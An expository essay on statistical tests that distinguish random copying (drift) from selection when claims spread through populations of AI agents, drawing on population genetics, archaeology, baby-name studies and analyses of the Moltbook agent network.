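# Telling selection from drift when beliefs spread through populations of AI agents

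## Drift, selection and the neutral model

Cultural evolution is the study of how ideas, words and designs become more or less common as people copy them from one another. Its models rest on two processes, drift and selection. Drift is change in how common things are that comes only from chance in who copies whom. Selection is a systematic tendency for people to adopt or keep one thing more often than its share of what they see would predict. Both terms and most of the mathematics come from population genetics, and researchers have since applied the mathematics to pottery, first names and patents. It can also describe AI agents, which are programs that run on a language model, read one another's messages and repeat some of what they read. When a group of agents comes to agree on a claim, their agreement may or may not be evidence for it. To find out, an observer first has to know how much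 agreement chance alone would produce.

Luck alone can produce complete agreement. Suppose that ten of twenty agents hold claim A and the other ten hold claim B. In every round, each agent picks one of the twenty at random, possibly itself, and adopts the claim that agent held in the previous round. No agent prefers A or B, yet all twenty hold the same claim after about 28 rounds on average.

### Why random copying ends in agreement

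The even split usually doesn't survive the first round. The number of agents holding A after one round behaves like the number of heads in twenty fair coin tosses, and exactly ten heads come up only 17.6 percent of the time. If twelve agents now hold A, each agent has a 60 percent chance of holding A after the next round, and nothing in the rules pulls the count back towards ten. From any mixed state, the group can also jump straight to unanimity. The chance of this can be tiny, but with twenty agents it never falls below one in 524,288 per round, so the group eventually becomes unanimous. Once everyone agrees, there is nothing else left to copy, so the count stops changing.

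A and B are variants, meaning competing claims, words or answers that an agent can adopt and pass on. Fixation is the end state in which one variant has replaced all others. In a neutral model, agents prefer no variant and copy each in proportion to how common it is. In some neutral models, agents also invent new variants occasionally, but the twenty agents follow the simplest model, which has no invention.

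Which claim wins? Each wins with a probability equal to its starting share. Ewens (2006), in *Mathematical Population Genetics*, gives three arguments for this, and two of them need no algebra. In the first, the expected share of A next round equals its share now, because agents copy in proportion. That holds for every round, so the expected share in the distant future still equals the starting share. But in the distant future the share is either 1 or 0, and an average of ones and zeros equals *p* only if the ones turn up with probability *p*. The second argument runs backwards. Trace every agent's claim to the agent it came from, then to the agent before that, and eventually all the lines lead to a single agent in the starting group. The rules treat all agents alike, so each of the twenty is equally likely to be that ancestor, and A wins if the ancestor held A. (The third argument checks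 that the starting share solves the equations for the fixation probability.)

A claim that starts with fifteen of twenty agents therefore wins 75 percent of the time, and a claim that starts with one wins 5 percent of the time. In a group of 2,000, a lone claim's chance is 0.05 percent. By Ewens's approximation, a lone claim that does win takes about 38 rounds to spread through twenty agents and about 4,000 rounds to spread through 2,000. Drift usually removes rare variants, as *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) also found for rare word sequences when a simple text model learns repeatedly from its own output.

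Permanent agreement requires a finite population and no innovation. In an infinite population, luck would average out and the split would stay at one half. The innovation rate, μ, is the probability that an agent produces a new variant instead of copying one. If μ is above zero, new variants keep disturbing any consensus. *Random drift and culture change* (Bentley, Hahn and Shennan, 2004) uses a standard approximation for the probability that two agents drawn at random hold the same variant, 1/(1 + 2*N*μ), where *N* is the number of agents. With 20 agents and one new variant per hundred choices, this probability is 71 percent. With 2,000 agents and the same innovation rate, it is 2.4 percent. A small group can therefore appear to have a settled opinion even while its members keep producing new variants.

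### Two versions of the model, and the size of the luck

The game with the twenty agents is the Wright-Fisher model, after the geneticists Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher. Everyone copies at once. If a share *p* of the agents hold A now, the chance that exactly *j* of them hold it next round is the binomial probability

C(*N*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*N* − *j*),

where C(*N*, *j*) counts the ways of choosing *j* agents out of *N*. The mean of the new share is *p*. Its variance, which measures how strong drift is in a single round, is

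*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*.

For an even split among twenty agents, the variance is 0.25/20 = 0.0125. Its square root, 0.112, is the typical size of the move, so luck alone commonly shifts the share by 11 percentage points, or two agents, in a single round. For 2,000 agents, the variance is 0.25/2,000 = 0.000125 and the typical move is 1.1 points. With a hundred times as many agents, the typical move per round is ten times smaller, but drift takes a hundred times longer to finish because that time grows in proportion to *N*. From an even split it is about 1.4*N* rounds, which gives the 28 rounds for twenty agents and about 2,800 rounds for 2,000.

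In the Moran model, published by the statistician Patrick Moran in 1958, agents change one at a time. *Random Copying in Space* (Blythe, 2011) explains it with a pool of baby names. At each step, one name is copied, and the copy displaces a name picked at random. The number of Adams goes up by one if the copied name is Adam and the displaced name is not, and down by one in the opposite case. Both events have probability *p*(1 − *p*), so the average change is zero, and the variance of one step is 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*². Each agent gets one turn on average in *N* steps, over which the variance adds up to about 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*, twice the Wright-Fisher figure. The variance is larger because some agents stay in place for a long time and can be copied many times, while others are replaced almost at once. For twenty evenly split agents, Ewens's exact formula gives 268 steps to fixation, or a little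 over 13 turns each. The fixation probabilities are the same as in the Wright-Fisher model.

A debate in which all agents answer, read the answers and answer again resembles the Wright-Fisher model. A shared page that agents edit one after another is closer to the Moran model. An analyst who mistakes one for the other will be wrong about the expected amount of drift by a factor of two, and ignoring uneven influence can cause a much larger error. Suppose there are 2,000 agents, but in each round only twenty, newly chosen at random, post anything, and every agent copies one of those twenty posts. The share of A then fluctuates as it would in a population of twenty. Geneticists express this through the effective population size, which *Cultural Transmission on the Taskscape* defines for cultural traits as the size of the ideal Wright-Fisher population with the same amount of drift as the real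 one. Here it is 20, regardless of the total number of agents. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty, 2022) examines how it depends on the way people learn a trait, the links between populations and the shape of the social network. For AI agents all of these are design choices, so the number of agents is a poor estimate of the effective size until someone has checked which agents read which others.

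### How strong selection must be to show

If the agents slightly prefer A, each copy of A counts for 1 + *s* and each copy of B for 1 when an agent chooses what to copy. With *s* = 0.01 and an even split, the chance of picking A rises from 50 to 50.25 percent. In each round, the share *p* of A grows by about *s* *p*(1 − *p*), which is a quarter of a percentage point in this example.

Selection's push of a quarter of a point a round is small compared with random moves of 11 points among twenty agents, or even 1.1 points among 2,000. But the pushes all go the same way while the random moves partly cancel, so after *t* rounds the total push has grown *t*-fold and the typical net random move only by the square root of *t*. Among 2,000 agents, the push catches up after about 20 rounds, long before drift could have determined which variant takes over. Among twenty agents it would need about 2,000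 rounds, and drift usually finishes in a few dozen. Whether selection or drift dominates therefore depends on how *s* compares with 1/*N*. If *s* times *N* is well below 1, the favoured variant fares almost exactly as a neutral one would.

Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, worked out the probability itself. He wrote for organisms that carry two copies of each gene. For *N* agents that hold one claim each, his formula becomes

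*u*(*p*) = (1 − e^(−2*Nsp*)) / (1 − e^(−2*Ns*)),

which shrinks to *u*(*p*) = *p* as *s* goes to zero. From an even start it gives A these chances of winning:

| Strength of selection | 20 agents | 200 agents | 2,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 0.001 | 50.5% | 55% | 88% |
| *s* = 0.01 | 55% | 88% | nearly 100% |
| *s* = 0.1 | 88% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The entries repeat along the diagonals because they depend only on the product *Ns*. Where drift is stronger than the number of agents suggests, the effective population size replaces *N*. A preference too weak to notice in a pilot with twenty agents can decide the outcome in a deployment with thousands. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery* (Tanaka, 2026) reports such a change between groups of eight and 800 language-model agents.

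A single win is still weak evidence of selection. If A starts with half the agents, it wins half the time by drift alone, so a win can favour selection over drift by a factor of two at most, whatever the size of the group. A win is stronger evidence if the claim started with one agent in 2,000 and the observer singled it out beforehand. With *s* = 0.01, such a claim has about a 2 percent chance of taking over, forty times the neutral 0.05 percent, although it still dies out about 98 percent of the time. The factor of forty doesn't apply if the observer picks the claim after it has won. When 2,000 agents start with 2,000 different claims and merely copy each other, one claim is certain to take over, and its rise will look very unlikely to anyone who studies only that claim.

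### Four reasons for spread

Suppose a group of coding agents disagrees about whether a function was removed from a software library in version 3 or version 4, and all of them end up believing it was version 4. The claim may have spread because it is correct, meaning true by a standard outside the population, such as the library's own code. But its truth can affect copying only if some agent looks at the code, runs a test or reasons from something it knows, and then holds on to the right answer more firmly than it would to the wrong one.

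The claim may also have spread because of its appeal, which covers any feature other than truth that makes agents more likely to adopt it. For example, the message that named version 4 may have included a vivid story about a security hole. Another possibility is prior pull, a model's tendency, because of its training, to produce a variant whatever its neighbours say. If most of the web pages in the training data mention version 4, agents will keep returning to it unprompted. The last possibility is chance, and the example of the twenty agents showed how far chance alone can spread a claim.

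Correctness, appeal and prior pull all count as selection, since each makes agents adopt a variant more often than its share of what they see would predict. They can act together, since training often inclines a model towards the truth. But prior pull has its own mechanism, which Ewens treats as mutation in two directions. If an agent that holds "version 3" switches to "version 4" without prompting with probability 0.03 per round, and the reverse switch has probability 0.01, the long-run average share of version 4 is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.01), or 75 percent, even though no agent prefers it when copying. If every agent dropped version 4, unprompted switching would bring it back.

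Conformity means adopting the majority claim more often than its share alone would predict. For example, suppose an agent asks three random others and goes with the majority. When 60 percent of the population hold claim A, the agent adopts A with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. When only 40 percent hold A, the probability is 0.352. The rule favors whichever claim is ahead, regardless of its content. From an even split, each claim still wins half the time, but it wins sooner than it would under random copying. Conformity amplifies A's lead whether A pulled ahead because agents checked it or by luck. A large majority among conformist agents is therefore no extra reason to think the claim is good.

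### From genes to pots and baby names

In 1968 Kimura proposed that most genetic variation within and between species comes from drift among variants that make no difference to survival. Biologists argued about this neutral theory for decades, but because of it, a biologist who invoked selection now had to show that it explained more than drift did. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* (Billiard and Alvergne, 2017) traces the parallel idea in the study of culture from the archaeologist Lewis Binford, who lacked the mathematics to pursue it in 1963, to the geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, who developed the mathematics in 1981.

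Neiman (1995), in *Stylistic Variation in Evolutionary Perspective*, applied neutral models to decorated pottery from Woodland-period Illinois. He treated decoration as selectively neutral and drift as sampling error in what potters learned from one another. According to Billiard and Alvergne, he compared the diversity of the pots with the diversity predicted by Ewens's sampling formula from genetics, and concluded that drift explained most of it. Hahn and Bentley (2003), in *Drift as a mechanism for cultural change*, studied the thousand most common American baby names for each sex in each decade of the twentieth century. They simulated parents who copy the name of a random baby from the previous time step or, rarely, invent a name. The simulation closely matched the observed distribution, in which a few names were very popular and many were rare. Ashley, absent from the list before the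 1950s, was the top girls' name of the 1990s, and the model can produce such a rise without giving the name any advantage.

In 2004, Bentley and colleagues extended the comparison to Neolithic pottery from the Merzbach valley in Germany and to citations of US patents. The patents fitted the neutral model only in part, since fewer of them were rarely cited than the model predicted. Bentley and colleagues suggested that this may be because patent rules force applicants to cite relevant work. The pottery seemed to fit well. However, Stephen Shennan and J. R. Wilkinson had already examined the same pottery with other statistics and found a preference for novelty in the later phases. In 2013, Anne Kandler and Shennan used a better test and rejected neutrality for the pottery.

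Baby names are a similar case. Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues (2012) concluded in *You Name It* that almost wholly deterministic forces govern the rise and fall of first names, although the resulting distribution resembles the one that pure drift would leave. A good fit to the neutral model therefore does not prove that chance produced the pattern. Weak selection also leaves hardly any trace in a small population, as the table shows. Preferences that swing back and forth can look neutral too. Kimura found that a variant whose advantage fluctuates around zero takes over the population with a probability equal to its starting share, just as a neutral variant does. Bentley and colleagues also point out that neutrality among the variants in the data does not imply neutrality among all conceivable variants. Agents may have discarded all the implausible claims before anyone began to count.

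Rejecting the neutral model does not identify the cause either. Correctness, appeal, prior pull and conformity can each lead to a rejection, and so can a population that does not mix as the model assumes. Blythe argues that a departure from neutral predictions does not imply selection, because spatial structure alone can change the diversity that random copying leaves. For example, two teams of agents that seldom read each other's messages may each drift to a different consensus, one on version 3 and the other on version 4. Together, they keep both claims for far longer than one well-mixed group of the same size would, though no agent prefers either one.

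## Defining the claims and recording what each agent saw

Every test against the neutral model starts from a count of how many agents hold each claim. To get it, an observer has to decide which messages make the same claim and what to treat as one agent. Either decision can change the count more than weak selection would.

### When two messages make the same claim

Suppose that the coding agents who disagree about version 3 and version 4 write twenty posts:

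| Wording | Posts |
|---|---|
| "Removed in version 4" | 6 |
| "Removed in version 4.0" | 3 |
| "Gone since the version 4 release" | 2 |
| "Version 4 removed it because of a security hole" | 3 |
| "Deprecated in version 3, removed in version 4" | 2 |
| "Removed in version 3" | 3 |
| "Version 3 dropped it" | 1 |

If every wording is a separate variant, there are seven variants, and the most common has 30 percent of the posts. If only the version that removed the function matters, there are two variants, and version 4 has 80 percent. The chance that two randomly drawn posts match, which is the sum of the squared shares, is 18 percent with the fine grouping and 68 percent with the coarse one. Bentley and colleagues used the approximation 1/(1 + 2*N*μ) for this chance, where N is the number of agents and μ is the innovation rate. For twenty agents with one post each, it implies a new variant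 in about every nine choices with the fine grouping and one in about every 85 with the coarse one.

Archaeologists face the same problem when they classify pottery. *Neutral Cultural Transmission in Time Averaged Archaeological Assemblages* (Madsen, 2012) argues that no natural set of classes exists and that researchers construct classes for their own purposes. The coarse grouping works well for a question about correctness because the posts in each group are either all true or all false. It is useless for a question about appeal because it hides the story about the security hole. Counting that story and the deprecation notice separately gives four variants, of which the plain claim about version 4 is the most common at 55 percent. Analysts should choose the grouping before they know which claim won, then repeat the test with a finer or coarser one.

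The simplest way to sort posts is to search for fixed text patterns. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) uses this method on notes that agents left one another on a public wiki. It looks for pairs of competing forms and drops any edit that uses both equally often. Patterns are easy to check but crude. For example, a search for "version 3" would also catch the two posts that mention version 3 only as the start of the deprecation.

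Embeddings can handle more varied text. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) used embeddings to sort posts by topic on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. They computed 20 typical embeddings for each of nine topics from 44,376 posts that two people had labelled, then gave every other post the topic of the nearest typical embedding. But topics are much broader than claims. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) caution that the distance between embeddings also reflects genre, length and a model's habitual phrasing. "Removed in version 3" and "Removed in version 4" are different claims, but they differ by one character, so their embeddings may be closer to each other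 than to those of their paraphrases.

A language model can also act as a judge. It reads a post and a list of known claims, then picks the claim that the post makes or flags a new one. This method handles paraphrase better, but the judge may miss the same things the agents miss if they all run on the same model.

Whatever the method, two people should label a random sample by hand, without seeing the machine's labels or the dates. If the machine gets 10 of 200 posts wrong, its error rate is 5 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 3 to 9 percent. Even a low error rate can create many false rare variants. If 1,000 posts all make one claim and the machine puts 2 percent of them each in a separate new group, the analyst counts 21 variants instead of one. Early and late posts need separate checks, because a machine that handles new wording badly can make a stable claim appear to decline.

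### What counts as one agent

In the neutral model, *N* is the number of members, each of which makes one choice per round. An analyst could count posts, accounts, runs (single sessions of an agent from start to finish) or underlying models as members.

Counting posts gives the most talkative agents the most weight. If one account wrote nine of the sixteen posts for version 4 above, and eleven other accounts wrote one post each, version 4 has 80 percent of the posts but the support of only eight of the twelve accounts, or 67 percent. Posting on Moltbook is far more lopsided. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) found that the top 1 percent of authors in five communities wrote 47.7 percent of the content. The apparent similarity between those communities arose mainly because a third of the agents posted in more than one of them. Among agents that kept to a single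 community, the topics were at least as distinct as on Reddit. Posts are also not independent of each other. *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that 32.9 percent of the Moltbook posts in its sample were exact duplicates.

If an agent remembers its earlier sessions, the account is a better unit than the run; otherwise, the run is better. Accounts and runs may not correspond one to one. On the wiki, for example, a run could change its username, and different runs sometimes used the same generic name.

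Twenty agents that run on one model count as twenty members of the population when measuring drift, because each makes its own choice. Their answers are not independent evidence of the truth, however, because they all learned from the same training data. If the model names the wrong version 90 percent of the time when asked alone, about 18 of the twenty agents will name it without reading anything from each other.

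Mixing models helps less than one might expect, because different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It reports a rate of 97 percent for two related Llama models, and finds that agreement is higher when models share a developer or are more accurate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. If errors are equally large and each pair has correlation ρ, averaging *n* forecasts reduces random error only as much as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.78, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more such models never raises that number above 1.3.

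### What to log

The log needs one entry per choice, with the time, the author and the full text. If it holds only labels, nobody can regroup the claims later.

The record also needs the agent's exposure, meaning the variants it could see just before it chose. Suppose half of all agents hold version 4, but six of the eight messages visible to one agent name version 4. If that agent copies a message at random, it will adopt version 4 with a probability of 75 percent. An analyst who knows only the overall share expects 50 percent, and may mistake copying for a preference. The best record of exposure is the exact text that the model received, in order, including its instructions. Nobody logged what the agents on the wiki read, so De Marzo and colleagues reconstructed what was visible to each one from the page it edited and the list of recent edits. This method shows what an agent could have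 read, which may be more than it did read.

Each entry should also include the model version. If an operator replaces the model halfway through, the new one may lean towards a different answer, and that answer will appear to win converts. Goyal and colleagues had no data on the models or prompts behind their Moltbook agents. The sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, also matters because it can make the same slight lean look like weak or overwhelming selection. If a model chooses between two one-word answers with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent at temperature 1, it picks the first 69 percent of the time at temperature 0.5 and almost always at temperatures near zero.

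Deleted messages should stay in the log, with the times at which they appeared and disappeared. Agents may have copied a message before a moderator removed it, and if the log keeps only the surviving messages, the moderator's preferences will look like the agents'. Listing only the most common claims leaves out most innovations, and a random half of the posts would miss about half of the claims that appeared only once. *Behind the Prompt* uses a dataset that covers 51.7 percent of the posts from Moltbook's first twelve days. Filtering by frequency can also exclude contests that one form had almost completely won, as when De Marzo and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the less common form had at least 5 percent of the uses.

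An agent's first choice is the cleanest data point, because from the second post on the agent may be repeating itself. Ten posts that name version 4, for example, may come from a single decision. De Marzo and colleagues therefore based their main tests of copying on first choices. A run that changed its name would count as new, but they argue that this can only weaken the copying they measured. First choices still reflect prior pull, and they can mislead if newcomers choose communities that already share their habits.

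### Why the time window should be short

Suppose twenty agents each hold one claim a day. On Monday, 14 hold A and 6 hold B. On Tuesday, 12 hold A and 8 hold C. On Wednesday, 15 hold C and 5 hold D. Each day has two claims, and between 60 and 75 percent of agents hold the leading one. Pooling the three days gives four claims, and the leading one has 43 percent. Archaeologists call this effect time-averaging, which occurs when a layer of soil mixes pots from many decades.

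Madsen measured the effect of pooling by simulating random copying in a population of 2,000 and combining the variants over windows of up to 8,000 rounds. He applied Slatkin's exact test, which checks whether a set of counts is plausible under neutrality, at a threshold that should wrongly reject 10 percent of neutral samples. In one setting, the average variant lasted about 12 rounds. The test still worked with a window ten times that long, but with a window a hundred times that long it wrongly rejected about 70 percent of samples. Madsen also saw signs of the opposite error, in which pooling made a population with weak conformity look neutral.

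A safe rule is to keep the window shorter than the average lifetime of a variant. In a steady population, the number of variants present equals the number that arrive per day times their average lifetime in days. If twelve variants are usually in circulation and three new ones appear each day, the average variant lasts four days, so daily counts are safe but weekly counts are risky.

Calendar time can be a poor measure of how much copying has occurred. On 5 February 2026, Moltbook changed its instructions so that agents would check the site every 30 minutes instead of every four hours. An agent that followed the instructions checked in six times a day before the change and 48 times a day after it.

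### Ruling out human hands

A claim can spread through agents' owners as well as through copying between agents. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how the owners of Moltbook agents write configuration files that set an agent's beliefs, topics and posting rules. If fifty owners put the same claim into those files, fifty agents will repeat it without having copied it from each other.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate human-directed agents from autonomous ones by the timing of their posts. Moltbook agents wake on a schedule, so Li expected an agent left alone to post at regular intervals and a human to interrupt that rhythm. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the mean gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.18, and gaps of 0.5, 1, 2 and 12.5 hours give 1.23. Li called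 agents below 0.5 autonomous and agents above 1.0 human-influenced.

The data covered 55,932 agents over fourteen days, but 82 percent of them had posted fewer than five times, which was too few to classify them. Of the remaining 9,838, Li classed 15.3 percent as autonomous, 54.8 percent as human-influenced, and 29.9 percent as in between. None of six widely reported phenomena, such as claims of consciousness and a mock religion about crustaceans, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

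These percentages are weak evidence about who was in charge. Li had no posts of known origin to test the method on, and relied mainly on a shutdown after which owners had to reconnect their agents. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent of the authors who posted had irregular timing, which Li reads as humans returning first. Yet Li also writes that scheduled agents resumed before human operators did. Li gives the length of the shutdown as 44 hours, but the timestamps in the paper are about 68 hours apart. A gap of that length can distort the measure by itself. An agent with twenty gaps of exactly four hours and one of 68 hours scores 1.9, well within the human-influenced range, unless the analyst excludes the shutdown. The new check-in interval has a similar effect. An agent that posted exactly as instructed, with ten gaps of four hours followed by thirty of half an hour,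 would score 1.1.

Scripts can be irregular too. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing, with rapid bursts separated by pauses, in 99 of the 100 most active persistent agents. The agents' median gaps between posts or comments were under four minutes and often under one. Li counted only posts, which makes the two studies' gaps harder to compare, but no human types at the pace Zerhoudi and colleagues found.

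In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi and colleagues argue more generally that nobody can use public data to classify a single post as autonomous or instructed, because a private instruction could have produced the same post at the same time. A reaction to outside news that comes faster than a human could send instructions is partial evidence of autonomy. Researchers can still measure differences between large groups of agents.

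People also continue to steer their agents after the initial setup. Lai and colleagues surveyed 53 owners of unusually distinctive agents, and about 94 percent had changed their agent's setup, roughly two thirds of them at least weekly. Moltbook does not record whether owners drafted the posts themselves. The number of owners is also uncertain. Li cites a security firm's finding, based on an exposed database, that about 17,000 people were behind 1.5 million claimed agents. *Form Without Function* uses public profiles and matches 106,916 owner accounts almost one to one with agents.

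In an experiment, researchers can avoid most of this by fixing and logging the instructions before it starts and letting nobody else post. With public data, they can group agents by owner where possible, remove duplicates and floods, and repeat the test without the suspect accounts. This could matter a great deal on Moltbook, where four accounts wrote 32 percent of the comments in Li's initial sample, nearly all on one day.

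Tests differ in how much of the log they need:

| Family of tests | Data needed | What most often spoils the data |
|---|---|---|
| How often each claim appears at one time | Counts of all variants, including rare ones, from a short window | Pooled time steps; missing rare variants |
| How claims rise, fall and replace one another | Counts at every time step, effective population size, deletions | Model updates; changes in how often agents check in |
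| Whether agents follow the majority | Exposure before each agent's first choice | Guessed exposure; agents that repeat themselves |
| Repeated runs at several sizes | Starting state and outcome of each run, who could read whom, fixed model version and temperature | Memory or messages shared between runs |
| Correctness, appeal and prior pull | Answers from agents asked alone, an outside standard of truth, several wordings of each claim | A grouping that merges plain and vivid wordings |
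| Chains of models trained on model output | Training text and output of every model in the chain, rules for filtering the text | Unrecorded filtering or outside text |

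## Testing how often each claim appears

The simplest tests need only a count of how many posts make each claim at one moment. The analyst works out what counts random copying tends to produce, then checks whether the observed counts are unusually lopsided or unusually even by comparison.

Suppose ten agents have each written one post, and the posts make three different claims between them. The posts can be split among the claims in eight ways, from 8-1-1 to 4-3-3. Random copying favours lopsided splits, because a claim that already appears in more posts is more likely to be copied again.

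### The Ewens sampling formula

In 1972 Ewens worked out how probable each split is in a small sample from a neutral population. His formula assumes that every invention is completely new and that copying has gone on long enough for inventions and losses to balance. It depends on the population only through θ (theta), which is twice the number of agents times the innovation rate, or 2*N*μ. Written with θ, Bentley and colleagues' approximation for the chance that two random agents agree is 1/(1 + θ).

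To see where the formula comes from, add the posts to the sample one at a time. Post number *i* makes a new claim with probability θ/(θ + *i* − 1), and otherwise it repeats a random earlier post. A claim that ends up with eight posts contributes a factor of θ for its invention and 1 × 2 × … × 7 for its seven copies, since there was one post to copy at first, then two, and so on. Allowing for the different orders in which the posts could arrive divides this by 1 × 2 × … × 8, which leaves θ/8. Every split into three claims contains θ exactly three times, so θ cancels once the analyst knows that there are three claims. For *n* posts and *k* claims with counts *n*₁, *n*₂, …, *n*ₖ, the probability of the split is

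*n*! / (*S*(*n*, *k*) × *n*₁ × *n*₂ × … × *n*ₖ × *t*).

*S*(*n*, *k*) is a Stirling number of the first kind, a standard constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The factor *t* corrects for ties: whenever *m* claims have the same count, it includes *m*!. For 8-1-1, the formula gives 3,628,800/(1,172,700 × 8 × 1 × 1 × 2) = 0.193. The full set is:

| Split | Neutral probability | Sum of squared shares | Product of counts |
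|---|---|---|---|
| 8-1-1 | 0.193 | 0.66 | 8 |
| 7-2-1 | 0.221 | 0.54 | 14 |
| 6-3-1 | 0.172 | 0.46 | 18 |
| 6-2-2 | 0.064 | 0.44 | 24 |
| 5-4-1 | 0.155 | 0.42 | 20 |
| 5-3-2 | 0.103 | 0.38 | 30 |
| 4-4-2 | 0.048 | 0.36 | 32 |
| 4-3-3 | 0.043 | 0.34 | 36 |

In about 65 percent of cases, one claim appears in at least six of the ten posts, even though no agent prefers it and the other two claims are still present.

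The number of claims also gives an estimate of θ. On average, *n* posts contain 1 + θ/(θ + 1) + … + θ/(θ + *n* − 1) claims, so finding three claims in ten posts gives an estimate of about 1.05. But Madsen warns that such estimates are too high on average and vary widely, and that larger samples improve them only slowly. With a θ of 1, a hundred posts contain 5.2 claims on average, and ten thousand contain only 9.8. The tests can be run without estimating θ.

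### Two tests built on the formula

The Ewens-Watterson test measures concentration by homogeneity, *F*, the sum of the squared shares in the table. (Geneticists call it homozygosity.) For a 5-3-2 split, *F* is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Only 4-4-2 and 4-3-3 are more even, so the probability that random copying produces a split at least as even as 5-3-2 is 0.103 + 0.048 + 0.043, or 19 percent. At the usual 5 percent level, the analyst rejects neutrality if random copying would produce a split at least as even as the observed one, or at least as lopsided, less than 2.5 percent of the time.

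Slatkin (1994), in *An exact test for neutrality based on the Ewens sampling distribution*, proposed ranking splits by their probability instead of by *F*. Slatkin (1996), in *A correction to the exact test based on the Ewens sampling distribution*, changed the ranking. In the table, a 7-2-1 split is more probable than 8-1-1 only because it can come about in six ways, depending on which claim gets seven posts, which gets two and which gets one, while 8-1-1 can come about in only three. Each way of reaching 8-1-1 has a probability of 0.064, compared with 0.037 for 7-2-1. The corrected test ranks splits by the probability of one such way, which is equivalent to ranking them by the product of the counts, with the smallest product as the most probable.

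The two tests usually agree for small samples, but they can disagree near the threshold. The twenty posts about the software library had seven wordings, with counts of 6, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1, which gives an *F* of 0.18. Random copying produces an *F* this low 9.2 percent of the time, while Slatkin's corrected test gives a tail probability of 4.3 percent. Neither is below 2.5 percent. But an analyst who had planned to test only for excessive evenness, at the 5 percent level, would reject neutrality with Slatkin's test but not with the other. Grouping the same posts by version number gives a 16-4 split, which is unremarkable by either test.

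The two tests can disagree much more on large samples. In one genetic data set with 16,975 copies of 24 variants, Slatkin found a tail probability of 0.998 with homogeneity and 0.282 with the corrected exact test. One variant had 14,866 copies, which makes *F* very high. But every other variant had at least 14 copies, and neutral samples normally include some very rare variants, so the sample was not at the lopsided extreme under the exact test. A list of claims that omits the rare ones could have a similar distribution.

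Madsen recommends Slatkin's test to archaeologists because it assumes nothing about the alternative to neutrality. Slatkin favoured it less strongly, and cautioned that the word "exact" does not make a test better. Homogeneity is a good choice for an analyst who suspects that selection favours diversity or removes new variants, because it arises naturally in models of either process. *Generalization of the Ewens sampling formula to arbitrary fitness landscapes* (2016) extends the theory to cases where some variants have an advantage, and *Limit Theorems for the Pitman-Yor Frequency Spectrum* (2026) derives the large-sample behaviour of *F* and similar sums in a related two-parameter model.

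Too much concentration suggests conformity, a strong advantage for one claim, or a penalty on new claims. Too little suggests that agents prefer rare claims, or that the sample mixes groups that seldom read each other. For example, if one group of fifty agents has settled on version 3 and another group of fifty on version 4, the combined sample is split 50-50. A single well-mixed neutral population with two claims would produce this split only 0.4 percent of the time.

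Software for these tests usually reports the total probability of all splits that rank no higher than the observed one, including the observed one. The most lopsided split therefore always scores 1, which can be mistaken for overwhelming evidence of conformity. In the example with ten posts, 8-1-1 scores 1 even though random copying produces it 19 percent of the time.

The trap affects part of a recent study. Lappo and Rosenberg (2026), in *Quo nomine vis vocari?*, applied Slatkin's test to the names of the 265 popes, who have used 81 names. They repeated the test after each new pope, starting with the 44th. Of the 222 tests, 83 did not reject random copying, and the other 139 gave scores above 0.975, which they read as conformity. The 44th pope was Sixtus III. By then there were 42 names, so one name had occurred three times or two names had occurred twice each. In fact, three popes had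 been called Sixtus. That split scores 1, but random copying would produce one like it 6 percent of the time, so the earliest of the 139 rejections does not meet the usual standard. The problem shrinks as the number of possible splits grows. The 222 tests are also not independent, because each list contains all the earlier ones.

### Why a landslide proves little

With ten posts and three claims, no outcome can lead to rejection at the 5 percent level. The most even split has a probability of 4.3 percent, and the most lopsided one has 19.3 percent. More posts help less than one might expect. For three claims, the most lopsided split of *n* posts has the probability

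*n* / ((*n* − 2)(*A*² − *B*)),

where *A* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(*n* − 1) and *B* = 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/(*n* − 1)². This is 0.056 for 50 posts (48-1-1) and 0.031 for 200 posts (198-1-1). The probability falls so slowly because *A* grows only with the logarithm of *n*. It takes about 360 posts before even the most extreme landslide falls below 2.5 percent. An observer who sees 99 percent of 200 agents make the same claim, with one agent holding each of two others, has no evidence against random copying from that count alone.

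The test works even less well when there are only two claims. Drift tends to push one claim towards taking over, so a lasting near-tie is more surprising under drift than a win for either claim. Among 200 posts, drift alone would produce a 199-1 split 17 percent of the time, and the test rejects drift only for splits of 106-94 or closer. Madsen gives a similar example with a hundred items, where a 51-49 split has a tail probability of about 1.2 percent.

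The test can also miss a cause that accounts for the whole pattern. Suppose 200 agents never read one another, and their training gives each a 75 percent chance of naming version 4. The typical result is 150 posts for version 4 and 50 for version 3. Random copying leaves a split at least this even 19 percent of the time, so the snapshot looks neutral although no agent copied another. The formula doesn't really apply here, because it assumes that each invention is a new variant, while these agents keep producing the same two answers. Madsen notes that a version of the neutral model with a fixed set of variants suits such cases better, but that archaeologists have hardly explored it.

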